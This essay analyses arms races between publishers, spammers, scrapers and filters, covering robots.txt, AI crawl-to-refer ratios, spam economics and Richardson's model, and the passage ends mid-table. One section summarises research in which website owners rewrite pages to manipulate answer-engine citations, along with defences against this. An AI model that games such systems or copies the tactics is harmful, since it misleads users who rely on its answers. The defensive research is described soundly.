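# Why technical fixes to incentive problems in online content markets tend to start lasting arms races, and how such races end

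## How web content has been paid for, and who is in conflict

Making web pages costs money, and publishers mostly earn it back from advertisers and subscribers, not by charging for each page read. Others can therefore profit by copying the pages, imitating them or burying them under junk. The usual response is a technical fix, such as a spam filter, a block on a program's access to a site, or a change to the formula that orders search results. These measures often work for a while. But as long as copying or faking is profitable whenever it gets through, somebody has a reason to look for a way around them, and the defenders then have a reason to spend again. Email spam, search ranking and ad blocking have followed this pattern for decades, and the collection of web pages by AI companies is the newest case.

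### The exchange of content for traffic

A search engine depends on a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages and copies them into an index. When a person types a query, the engine ranks the indexed pages and shows a list of links, each with a title and a line or two of text. The person has to click a link to read more, and the publisher (anyone who puts content online and bears the cost of making it, from a news company to a hobbyist) benefits from that click. In *The AI-Powered Web Is Eating Itself*, Mann gives the example of a food blogger with a lasagna recipe. A visitor from Google would see the ads on the page, and might buy cookware through a link that earned the blogger a commission or subscribe to a newsletter.

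Nobody ever put this exchange in writing. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol on consent and payment, notes that the web's technical standards have no place for it, because a server hands a page to whoever requests it, and that publishers tolerated crawlers because traffic came back. The terms were good for publishers. Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, put the older search crawlers at a couple of page fetches, or fewer, for each visitor sent. Both write for Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of roughly a fifth of websites and sells tools for blocking AI crawlers, so it has an interest in how such numbers look.

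### What training and answer engines change

To train a language model, a company copies pages in bulk and adjusts the model to predict their text. The finished model draws on all of them at once, and nobody can tell which page contributed to a given answer, so there is no link for a reader to follow. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's long-term design, held a workshop on the matter with AI companies and publishers in September 2024. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records that participants saw search crawling as at least partly in publishers' interest, while several pointed out that AI training offered publishers no such return.

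An answer engine is a search product that generates an answer from web pages so that the user doesn't have to visit them. Examples include ChatGPT's search feature and Google's AI Overview, the generated text above the ordinary results. Answer engines usually link to their sources, but readers may not follow the links.

Readers mostly don't click through to websites when Google shows an AI Overview. By mid-2026, an Overview appeared on about 40% of Google searches in the United States. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites two randomized experiments in which Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an observational panel. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages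 without one, and clicked a source cited inside the Overview about 1% of the time. The panel alone could not show that Overviews caused the difference, since people may click less anyway on the kinds of questions that trigger them, but the randomized experiments address this problem.

For a single large site the loss can be much smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions before and after Google switched on Overviews for American users. Search visits to the English versions fell by about 5%, or some 100 million a month. That figure averages over all search traffic, including readers outside the United States and queries with no Overview, so it does not contradict the 40%. Some small publishers report far worse losses. The music site Stereogum, one of the cases in *Measuring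 Google AI Overviews* (2026), blamed Overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue, though a publisher's own explanation for its lost income is weak evidence. Google says Overviews make searching easier and send people on to useful pages, possibly more of them than before. The experiments and the Wikipedia comparison are both evidence against that, at least as a general claim.

Chatbots send even fewer people to other websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that they visited an outside website in connection with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. This is partly because people also use ChatGPT for drafting and calculation, which never required a web page.

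### Counting pages taken against visitors sent

The number that publishers quote most is the crawl-to-refer ratio, which Cloudflare introduced in July 2025. The calculation is simple:

crawl-to-refer ratio = (web pages that a company's crawlers request) ÷ (page visits that arrive with that company named as the referrer)

The referrer is a line that a browser normally sends with a click, naming the site the reader came from. A ratio of 5 means the company fetched five pages for every visitor it sent. The 2025 figures come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). The 2026 figures come from SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data. SEOmator sells search optimization software. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Perplexity runs an answer engine.

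| Company | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

These numbers need careful handling. Search Engine Journal collected seven values for Anthropic, from 2,237 to 70,900, that outlets had published within about thirteen months and credited to Cloudflare. Some covered a week and others a month or a quarter. All of them combine a company's training crawler, which cannot send visitors to a site, with the program that fetches a page when a user asks a question. They also miss every visit that arrives without a referrer, which includes clicks from Claude's app and probably from other companies' apps. Belson and Rhea disclosed that problem when they launched the metric, but could not say how large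 it was.

Within two weeks in October 2026, nearly all of ChatGPT's links to SEOmator's own site stopped carrying a referrer, and OpenAI's weekly ratio on Cloudflare jumped from 361 to 1,995. Yet visits from ChatGPT to that site, which SEOmator could still recognize by a tag in the link, rose 48% from September to October. Missing referrers therefore make the 782 in the table too high, and nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

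Despite these problems, the figures support a rough comparison. Google sends a visitor for every few pages it fetches, while the AI companies in the table send one for every several hundred or several thousand. Shi and colleagues, who don't sell blocking tools, also find that ChatGPT sends people onward much less often than Google does. The terms can also improve for websites. Anthropic's ratio of pages fetched to visitors sent fell about 99-fold in ten months, which SEOmator attributes to Claude beginning to show links that people click.

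The ratio also doesn't measure harm. A publisher whose pages Anthropic fetched 484 times for one visitor has not lost 483 readers. It has lost the visits it would have received if the answer had not been there, and the experiments are better evidence of that loss. Google fetches far fewer pages per visitor than the other three, yet its Overviews have the best-documented effect on publishers' traffic.

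### Publishers, crawlers and filters

Publishers want readers, who bring ad income, subscriptions, sales or, in Wikipedia's case, new contributors. They also want to keep their server bills down. Otherwise, their interests differ. A shop may be delighted when a chatbot's answer includes its product description, while a newspaper that depends on page views may regard a chatbot's use of its articles as theft.

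Companies that run crawlers want complete, fresh copies of pages as cheaply as possible. How much they care about a publisher's goodwill depends on what they do with the copies. A search engine needs continued access to sites, but a company collecting training text can manage without any particular site. One AI company told the IAB workshop that there were "plenty of tokens available" even if many publishers opted out. Other firms scrape the web and sell what they collect to other businesses, so a publisher often cannot tell who ends up with its work. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* describes a report by the media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein that identified 21 such firms.

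A filter is a system that decides which content or traffic gets through, such as a spam filter, a ranking penalty or an ad blocker. Bot-blocking services protect publishers from crawlers, ad blockers protect readers from publishers' ads, and search engines' ranking penalties protect searchers from publishers who try to game the results. So publishers rely on some filters and try to get past others. Every mistake hurts whoever runs the filter, because users leave if it lets in too much junk or blocks something they wanted.

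One company can hold all of these positions. Google runs Googlebot, which made nearly a quarter of all crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in October 2026. Its ranking system determines which pages searchers see. Google also owns YouTube, and its Overviews compete for readers' time with the pages they draw on. Google has begun to sell advertising in the Overviews, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out, so it can still earn money from readers who stop there.

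The combination limited what publishers could refuse. Until 2026, Liu explains, a site could keep its text out of Overviews only by leaving Google Search or by giving up the descriptive snippet under its links, which reduces clicks. A site could refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on its content without any penalty, but this had no effect on Overviews. After an order from the UK's competition regulator, Google added a separate opt-out, opened it to every site on 31 August 2026, and promised that using it would not affect ranking. Liu followed about 200,000 sites into mid-November and found almost no sign that any had opted out, even among those that already blocked other AI crawlers. Liu thinks this is probably because an Overview still brings some clicks and visibility, and a site that withdraws loses its place to a competitor. Each publisher, acting alone, can therefore do better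 by staying in, even if it strongly dislikes the terms.

### Incentive problems and technical fixes

An incentive problem arises when a party gains from conduct whose costs fall mostly on others. PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio* gives the example of PatronView, a database for researching charitable donors, which recorded about 117,000 requests a day from Amazon's crawler. PatronView paid to serve the pages that Amazon collected.

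PatronView responded by blocking the crawler. This is a technical fix, meaning a measure in software or protocol that makes a behavior harder without changing the reward for succeeding at it. The block doesn't make PatronView's pages less valuable to Amazon or to anyone else who wants a copy.

A little notation helps here. Suppose that each attempt at the conduct costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p*, and pays *V* when it succeeds. The attempt is worth making as long as

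*pV* > *c*.

A technical fix lowers *p*, or raises *c* by forcing a detour, and *V* stays where it was. A measure that changes the payoff works on *V* itself. If Amazon owed PatronView a fee for every page it copied, each copy would be worth less to Amazon by the amount of the fee, whichever route the crawler took to get it. Mann compares this to pollution rules. Before emissions standards, smoke cost a factory nothing, and afterwards the factory had to measure it, cut it or pay for it. (Payment schemes for web content do exist, and have troubles of their own.)

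The two kinds of measure are defined by how they work, not how well they work. A fix that kept *pV* below *c* would end the conduct without changing *V*. But *p* and *c* depend partly on how the other side responds, and a large *V* gives it a lasting reason to respond.

### How robots.txt works

The oldest technical fix for unwanted crawling is a plain text file. In 1993 and 1994 some crawlers, then usually called robots, swamped web servers with rapid-fire requests or fetched the same files over and over. Members of a mailing list for robot authors agreed on a remedy, and Martijn Koster wrote it up. The owner of a site places a file named robots.txt at the site's top level. Each group of lines in it names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to mean all of them, and then lists the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch. Two lines are enough to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from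 a whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A cooperative crawler downloads this file, looks for its own name and follows the rules it finds there. Only the crawler applies these rules, so the server will still send a "disallowed" page to any program that asks for it, and a crawler can give a false name or skip the file entirely. The original document, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), said the scheme was "not enforced by anybody". *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made it a formal standard. Three of its four authors gave Google as their address, and it states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

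Search engines mostly obeyed robots.txt because they needed publishers and publishers wanted to be found. AI crawling lacks that mutual interest, and measurements show that AI crawlers often ignore the file. US law has not so far solved this problem. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented its robots.txt, and likened the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, cautions that the ruling depends on the wording of one section of copyright law. It remains open whether ignoring the file breaks other laws, such as those on trespass or computer access.

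## What makes a conflict an arms race

When a crawler ignores robots.txt, the site's owner can block it at the server, and the crawler's operator can respond by giving it a false name. This exchange may become an arms race, a contest in which each side's investment of money, staff time or computing power worsens the other's position and so leads the other to invest more.

In an arms race, each side has to respond to the other's changes. The biologists Dawkins and Krebs set the same condition for evolution in *Arms races between and within species*. A predator's adaptation has to provoke a counter-adaptation in its prey, and the reverse. They also distinguished the race from a single chase, such as a fox catching a rabbit. A spam message getting past a filter is like one of these chases, while the race is the long process by which spammers and filter makers learn from their failures.

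A one-off fix is a measure that the other side doesn't try to get around. The original robots.txt agreement was nearly one. The people who wrote early crawlers gained nothing by overloading servers, so most had no reason to evade a rule meant to prevent it.

Showing that a conflict is an arms race requires evidence that one side spends more because the other did. Rising budgets on both sides are not enough. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that two countries' military spending can grow together because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both fear a third country. Similarly, a mail provider's filtering bill may rise because it has more customers.

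### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war mathematically. His model has two rivals, A and B, whose levels of arms are *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which one party's arms level rises. The number *k* measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms. The number *a* is the burden, which Richardson called fatigue. The more arms A already has, the harder it is to add more. The last term, *g*, is A's grievance, a push to arm even if B had no arms. B has its own reaction *l*, burden *b* and grievance *h*. In a contest over web content, *x* could be what publishers spend on blocking and *y* what scrapers spend on evasion. The grievances would then reflect what each side stands to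 gain or lose, such as the profit from copied pages.

Spending stops changing when both left-hand sides are zero. With positive burdens, reactions and grievances, the two sides settle at such a point if

*ab* > *kl*,

that is, if the burdens multiplied together exceed the reactions multiplied together. Otherwise spending grows without limit.

Suppose that both sides have a burden of 1 and a grievance of 1. If each has a reaction of 0.5, they settle where 0.5*x* − *x* + 1 = 0, which gives a level of 2 each. If each has a reaction of 1.2, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = 0.2*x* + 1, which is always positive, so neither side ever stops adding. Starting from nothing, each side's spending develops like this (the units are arbitrary):

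| Time | Reaction 0.5 | Reaction 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

A race can therefore persist without escalating. With a reaction of 0.5, the two sides reach a steady state, in which both keep spending but neither side's spending grows. Each spends 2 but would spend only 1 if the other spent nothing, so half of the spending is a response to the rival. Each side's spending also still depends on changes in the other's. If A's grievance doubles to 2, A settles at about 3.3 and B rises to about 2.7, although nothing in B's own circumstances has changed. This dependence distinguishes a steady race from an ordinary fixed cost such as electricity, where no opponent is adapting. The methods can also keep changing while the budgets stay flat, as when a filtering team of constant size works on new tricks every year.

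Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each side has a burden of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival. Any two sides settle down, but with three, each side's combined reaction is 1.2, which is more than its burden, so they escalate without limit. This may matter for the web, where a publisher can face scrapers and search engines at the same time.

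The model is better for sorting out possibilities than for forecasting. Smith finds limited evidence that such equations hold steadily for real military spending. They fitted India and Pakistan fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The model assumes that B reacts to A's spending by spending more, but spammers do think, at least about money, and one facing a better filter might give up instead.

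### How races stop

John Klensin, an engineer who had worked on internet applications since the late 1960s, argued in a 2005 article on spam that a true arms race is marked by positive feedback, with every escalation bringing a counter-escalation. He wrote that such a race ends only when one party simply stops, is forced out by outside pressure, or is exhausted economically. He thought spam was a particularly bad case because a new defense was expensive, while the spammers' most obvious response, sending more mail, cost them almost nothing. The defenders would therefore run out of money first.

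Contests over web content can end in four ways: removing the incentive, raising cost and complexity, regulation, or abandonment. Regulation is one form of Klensin's outside pressure; he wanted lawmakers to act before engineers designed anything. Abandonment matches his case of a party that stops. Raising the cost resembles his economic exhaustion, but a party can quit before it goes broke, once it finds that *pV*, the chance of success times the payoff, has fallen below the cost *c*.

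Klensin's list doesn't include removing the incentive as a separate item, but it should. If one spammer goes to jail or runs out of money, somebody else can still sell to the same customers, whereas nobody has a reason to take over once *V* itself is gone.

Klensin's list also leaves out races that never stop. Dawkins and Krebs described races that cycle endlessly, as well as races in which one lineage drives the other extinct or one or both sides reach an optimum. Their example of a mutual optimum was flowers and bees. The old exchange between search engines and publishers, in which publishers provided pages and received traffic, was perhaps similar.

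### Spam as overuse of a commons

In *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* (2009), Plice, Pavlov and Melville argue that an arms race is the wrong model for spam. In an ordinary arms race, they write, when one side spends more, the other is worse off and may eventually give up. They think better filters can instead make spamming more rewarding.

They compare spamming to fishing. Spammers all draw on recipients' attention, much as boats draw on one stock of fish. A spammer who sends another message keeps whatever it earns, while the attention it uses up is a loss to every spammer. Starting out is cheap, so newcomers keep arriving until the average spammer makes no profit. If everyone then installs a better filter, it blocks most messages from all spammers, but a message that gets through lands in a nearly empty inbox, where the recipient is more likely to notice it. Sending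 becomes profitable again, and spammers send more until the profit disappears.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *p* be the share of spam that gets past the filter, and let *D* be the amount delivered, scaled so that nobody reads any spam when *D* = 1. Each delivered message earns 1 − *D*, and sending a message costs 0.05. Spammers keep joining until the average earnings per message sent, *p*(1 − *D*), equal 0.05. The total they send is *D*/*p*.

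| Share let through | Spam delivered | Spam sent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 6% | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

A filter that blocks 90% of spam roughly halves the amount people receive and makes the total sent more than five times as large. But a filter that blocks 95% makes spamming unprofitable, because even a message to an empty inbox no longer covers its cost. Plice and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that "no amount of spending on better filters will be enough". In practice, though, spam is so cheap to send that a filter would have to be extraordinarily good to make it unprofitable. *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Pavlov, Melville and Plice, 2005) cites an estimate that one response per 100,000 messages was often enough to break even.

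### Testing the commons account

The 2005 paper simulates an organization with 10,000 inboxes over seven years. From the third year, a filter discards a fixed share of the incoming spam. Less spam reaches each inbox, the response rate and the sponsors' profits rise, and total volume exceeds what it would have been without the filter.

This result depends on the assumption that people read a larger fraction of their spam when they get less of it. Pavlov and colleagues had some evidence linking volume to response. A survey had found that people read less spam as its volume grew, spammers said much the same, and customers of a company operating from Finland were less likely to visit its links when it emailed them more often. But those customers had agreed to receive the emails, and none of this evidence shows that people go back to reading spam after their inboxes are cleaned up.

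Total volume can also rise without spammers crowding each other. Eaton, MacDonald and Meriluoto (2008), in *Spam*, model a single spammer. The filter blocks each message with probability *q*, and the spammer can send *n* variants to the same person, so the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − *qⁿ*. Suppose a message costs 4% of what the spammer expects to earn by reaching someone. With almost no filtering, the best choice is about one message per person. It rises to 9.2 when the filter blocks 90% of messages, then falls below one at 96%. Volume rises and collapses in the same way in the fishing story, but there it depends on a shared fishery. Klensin also expected spammers to respond to filters by sending more, simply because extra messages were nearly free.

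In Reshef and Solan (2005), in *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, many spammers compete for users with good and bad filters. There, better filters increase total spam only if sending is cheap enough, and people who keep their old filters may then receive more of it. Raising the cost of sending always reduces the total. (Reshef worked for Blue Security, an anti-spam company.)

The commons researchers also collected data, but the data barely support their account. In *Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail*, Melville, Stevens and colleagues (2006) analyzed 47 million messages received over a year and found no growth trend in spam. One year of mail to one sample of users can't refute a prediction about the whole internet, but it is a reason to be cautious about the press reports of ever-growing volume that Plice and colleagues later cited.

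### What evidence would separate the two descriptions

An arms race and an overused commons can exist together. In a later model by Pavlov, Plice and Melville, presented in *A Communication Model with Limited Information-Processing Capacity of Recipients*, spammers wear down the filter while software companies keep repairing it, and total volume still rises. In such cases, it is useful to ask how much of the spammers' behavior each mechanism explains.

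Volume alone can't show which mechanism is at work, since both can increase it. Response rates would help more. If the commons account is right, each delivered message should earn more after filters improve, even for spammers who have changed nothing. If evasion explains the increase, the gains should go to spammers who found a way through, and their messages should change in ways that defeat the new filter. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, proposes a method that includes filters in the study of how spam evolves, whereas earlier work relied on archives of old messages. It would also help to know whether newcomers or established spammers send the additional mail.

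The closest thing to a natural experiment began on 11 November 2008, when the Californian hosting company McColo lost its internet connection. Its servers controlled several botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam. Global spam fell by as much as 60%, according to reports cited in Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009). Google (2009) found that volume had returned to its old level by the second half of the following March. Under the commons account, spam recovered because spammers moved in on attention that had become available, whereas under the arms race account it recovered because spammers rebuilt what they had lost.

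Later shutdowns slightly favor the second explanation. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) records that spam recovered in less than a month after the provider 3FN went down in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did. Two days is very little time for new businesses to start up, so it seems more likely that operators switched to backups they had prepared, though Real Host may also have mattered less to begin with. The evidence on who sent the new spam is mixed. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) reports that the number of spammers had decreased, but the number of sources identified as spammers was still climbing. Without response rates from before and after, the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

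### Bill Gates's prediction

On 24 January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved". CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* reports that he was counting on a way to verify senders' identities and some form of small payment for sending email. In Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, a Microsoft spokesman described the goal more modestly as a "very manageable level" of spam. At the time, spam made up around 60% of email.

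Two years later, security companies told CRN that Gates had been wrong, but they sold spam protection and had a commercial interest in saying so. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* noted that spam still consumed huge amounts of bandwidth and storage, but that modern filters had greatly reduced its effect on people's daily lives. Even Plice and colleagues grant that Gates was right if success means a tolerable inbox.

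Filters did most of what users wanted, which counts against the view that technical fixes can't solve incentive problems. The payment scheme, which would have raised the cost of every message, had little to do with this. Eaton and colleagues wrote in 2008 that nobody had yet put such pricing into practice.

Meanwhile spammers kept sending more. The average user without protection received 36,000 spam messages in 2007 and 45,000 in 2008, according to figures from Google's email security network in eWeek's *Google*, even though McColo was offline for the last seven weeks of 2008. Providers had to receive and sort all of this, and *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) still estimated the annual cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion. So the filters had made email usable but had not ended the race. It is harder to say whether the race was still escalating, because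 a spammer with a botnet can send 25% more messages while increasing spending by far less than 25%.

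## Why a technical fix tends to start a race: the argument step by step

Most of the argument that technical fixes start arms races is already present in Klensin's article on spam. Evasion here means changing one's conduct so that a fix no longer catches it. The argument has six premises:

1. The fix leaves the payoff for each success in place.
2. It acts on something that the other side can change.
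3. Evasion costs less than it recovers.
4. The evader learns cheaply what gets through.
5. The defender gains by answering the evasion.
6. Neither side can leave the contest without loss.

If all six hold, a fix leads to evasion, which leads to another fix, and each side keeps spending because the other does. But each of the six fails for some fixes.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A spammer pays $100 to send a million messages, and ten recipients buy something, earning the spammer $50 each. The profit is $400. Then a mail provider installs a filter that stops 90% of the messages. Sales fall from ten to one, so the spammer loses $50 on every million messages.

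The spammer can quit or pay $60 for a trick that brings sales back up to five, such as software that words each message differently. Five sales earn $250, and the messages and the trick together cost $160, which leaves a profit of $90. That is less than a quarter of the old profit but more than the spammer would get by quitting, so the contest continues.

Whether the trick is worth buying also depends on how long it lasts. While it works, the spammer makes a profit of $150 per million messages before paying for the trick, and so recovers the $60 after 400,000 messages. If the provider detects the trick sooner, the spammer would have done better to quit. If the trick lasts for ten million messages, it costs only $6 per million.

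### The payoff and the cost of reaching people

A spammer cares about what the average message earns, and a filter lowers that average even if each sale pays as much as before. Schneier (2005) writes in *Combating Spam* that a filter that catches 99% of spam makes sending it 100 times more expensive. If so, the unchanged payoff per sale may not matter much.

But Schneier's own figures show that spam could remain cheap even then. Spammers charged less than a hundredth of a cent per message. At a hundred times that rate, each delivered message would still cost less than a cent. That is about what advertisers paid to reach one reader with a full-page color magazine ad (0.9 cents), and far less than the cost of a third-class letter (over 50 cents).

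The payoff also determines how much evasion is worth. In the example, the spammer would pay up to $150 for the trick. If each sale earned $500 instead of $50, the filter alone would leave a profit of $400, and the trick would be worth up to $2,000 on top of that. So a fix that ends the conduct when the stakes are low may only start a contest when they are high. (If the commons account of spam is right, better filters can even raise the payoff of each message that gets through.)

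### Features an evader can and cannot change

According to *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), tools that block scrapers typically detect them by a combination of stated name, internet address, pattern of requests, and TLS fingerprint (the way a program sets up an encrypted connection). A crawler's operator can change all of these, but some are easier to change than others. Giving a false name takes one line of code, while getting many new addresses costs money.

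A defender can therefore rely on whatever is hardest for an attacker to change. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook did this. Phishers, who trick people into giving up their passwords, were sending messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers broke it up with punctuation, formatting tags and images. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports, internet addresses and the odd formatting, so the phishers needed botnets and worldwide networks of relay computers to disguise where they were. Facebook defeated that attack, but similar ones kept coming.

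Features that are hard to fake aren't always safe, because an attacker may be able to borrow a real one. For example, malicious software on a user's computer connects from that user's address. One such program, Koobface, also got around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, by showing them to the computer's owner with a warning that the system would shut down unless they were solved. Many people complied, and Koobface passed their answers to Facebook.

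An attacker can also turn a filter against someone else. Schneier's *The Commercial Speech Arms Race* (2009) describes how Google began to remove advertisers who clicked on their own ads to inflate their income. People then built programs that clicked on competitors' ads, hoping Google would remove the competitors. When Google lowered the ranking of sites with links from disreputable pages, people created such links to their rivals. The defender then has to detect attempts to frame others as well as the original abuse.

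The objection holds when the fix acts on something the evader needs in order to get paid and can't easily replace. Few filters do that, since most check the wording, address or behavior of the content or its source.

### Attacks that never pay

A way around a filter can exist without anybody using it. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* makes the best case for this point. Many attacks that work on one victim lose money once the attacker counts the cost of the failures. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This may occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

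Choosing targets can be just as hard. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find some visible trait that is about 500 times more common among the profitable people than among everyone else. Even an attacker who gains access may not get any money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password usually needs an accomplice who will receive the money and pass it on in a form the bank can't reverse. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that the supply of such accomplices, rather than of passwords, limits this business.

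Research on ordinary crime suggests the same thing. Better locks and street lighting resemble technical fixes because they make theft harder without making the goods less valuable. Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of such measures in a 2008 paper, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarizes. Evaluators found that crime had moved or changed form in 26% of the instances where they looked for it. In 27%, the benefits spread beyond what the measure had targeted. When crime did shift, the shift tended to be smaller than the reduction.

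These findings refute the idea that evasion always follows. But they apply less well to spam or scraping, where the cost of evasion grows more slowly with the number of targets. Klensin points out that getting past a lock takes a burglar time and tools and increases the risk of getting caught, whereas a spammer in 2005 needed little time or equipment and faced little risk. A burglar also has to break into each house separately, while a program that evades a filter can be used on millions of inboxes. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, and it includes attacks that spread by spam. It considers scalable attacks a minority of all attack types, but notes that they are so visible that they attract competitors and stronger defenses.

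So the premise that evasion is profitable is plausible for automated copying and posting, but doubtful for anything that requires individual attention to each target. Automation can move an activity from the second group to the first. If a program can research a million people's dogs at almost no cost, an attack that relies on that research may become profitable.

### Hiding the filter's verdict

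Filters often reveal their decisions. A blocked crawler may receive an error code, and a spammer can open an email account, send test messages to it and see which arrive. In *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, Plice and colleagues complain that defenders pay heavily for this information while spammers get it free. They compare this to NATO letting the Warsaw Pact look up which of the Pact's codes had been broken.

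Defenders don't have to do this. A blocking tool can send a decoy page instead of an error. Stein and colleagues describe letting a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else. Plice and colleagues wanted to go further and create huge numbers of fake email accounts that would answer spam, so that spammers would waste money on customers who didn't exist.

An evader can still track income. In the invented example, the spammer would expect three sales from the first 300,000 messages if there were no filter. If there are none, something has probably changed, since bad luck alone would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Finding this out costs $30, while sending a few messages to a test account costs practically nothing. Secrecy can therefore make learning slower and more expensive, which may be enough to make a barely profitable operation lose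 money, but it can't prevent learning. It also hurts honest users, who don't know to complain when their legitimate messages silently disappear.

### When answering does more harm than good

A defender who has been evaded might do best to leave things alone. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, show how this can happen with answer engines. In their model, website owners rewrite pages to get cited more often. The platform compares the pages before and after, and can make a page less likely to be cited if it shows signs of manipulation. The trouble is that useful pages may show the same signs. Let *ρ* be the correlation between a page's quality and its signs of manipulation. With some of the constants combined, the platform's best penalty is

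*α* = (*B* − *Kρ*) / *M*, or zero if this is negative.

Here *B* measures how strongly the penalty reduces citations of the rewritten pages, *K* measures the harm to good pages, and *M* is a positive number that reflects how costly it is to increase the penalty. The higher the correlation, the weaker the best penalty. Once *ρ* exceeds *B*/*K*, the platform does best not to penalize manipulation at all. (The formula is an approximation that holds for small penalties.)

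Xu and colleagues also simulated five rounds of such a contest over shopping pages, in which the platform defended itself by warning its model about manipulation. The rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims, the warning soon undid little of the damage, and the answers remained worse than they would have been without manipulation. The researchers suggest giving credit for good content as well as penalizing bad content. A rewrite earns credit for bringing out facts that the original page supports, such as a battery life of eight hours, but not for adding that the product is "industry-leading". In their tests, this approach beat the best rival defense by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a score that combines resistance to manipulation with the usefulness of the answers. The evidence comes from simulated website owners, and real ones might find ways to earn credit without improving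 their content.

This objection is right that there is an exception. If junk and good content look too similar, the defender may stop responding, and the race then ends with the manipulation still in place.

More often, a defender has good reason to respond, and quickly. In a phishing attack that Stein and colleagues charted, the attackers used each hijacked account to hijack others, and the number of messages climbed until Facebook detected the attack in its eighth hour. Stein and colleagues argue that a crude filter today can be better than a precise one tomorrow, because by then the attack will have reached many more people.

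The defender's answer also doesn't have to benefit everybody. Klensin observes that a good lock may slightly increase the neighbor's risk of burglary. He thinks a better filter similarly shifts spam to people with worse filters, but the provider that installs it still gains. He also worries that this would weaken the pressure for laws against spam, since the people with the most resources would suffer least from spam.

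### The price of leaving

A publisher can leave the contest over AI crawling by blocking the crawlers, but *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites research in which large publishers that did so got less traffic than they would have otherwise. A mail provider that gave up filtering would presumably lose customers even faster.

But some participants lose little by leaving. *When Search Eats the Web* assumes in its model that high-quality publishers have alternatives to the open web. In the commons account, the average spammer makes no profit and so loses nothing by quitting.

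In the invented example, a spammer with a good job offer may quit, but anyone who can use the same trick and has no better option can still earn the $90. The premise therefore has to apply to the two roles rather than to every person in them. For each role, there must always be someone who would lose by giving it up or gain by taking it over.

### How each ending changes the numbers

In the example, the spammer's profit from a million messages is

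profit = *nV* − *C* − *E* − *F*,

where *n* is the number of sales after evasion, *V* is what each sale pays, *C* is the cost of sending the messages, *E* is the cost of evasion, and *F* is the expected penalty. The spammer carries on if this is more than the same time and money would earn elsewhere. Each way of ending a race changes a different part of that comparison.

| Ending | Change in the example | Income | Costs and penalties | Profit |
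|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $250 | $160 | $90 |
| Removing the incentive | A sale pays $30 instead of $50 | $150 | $160 | −$10 |
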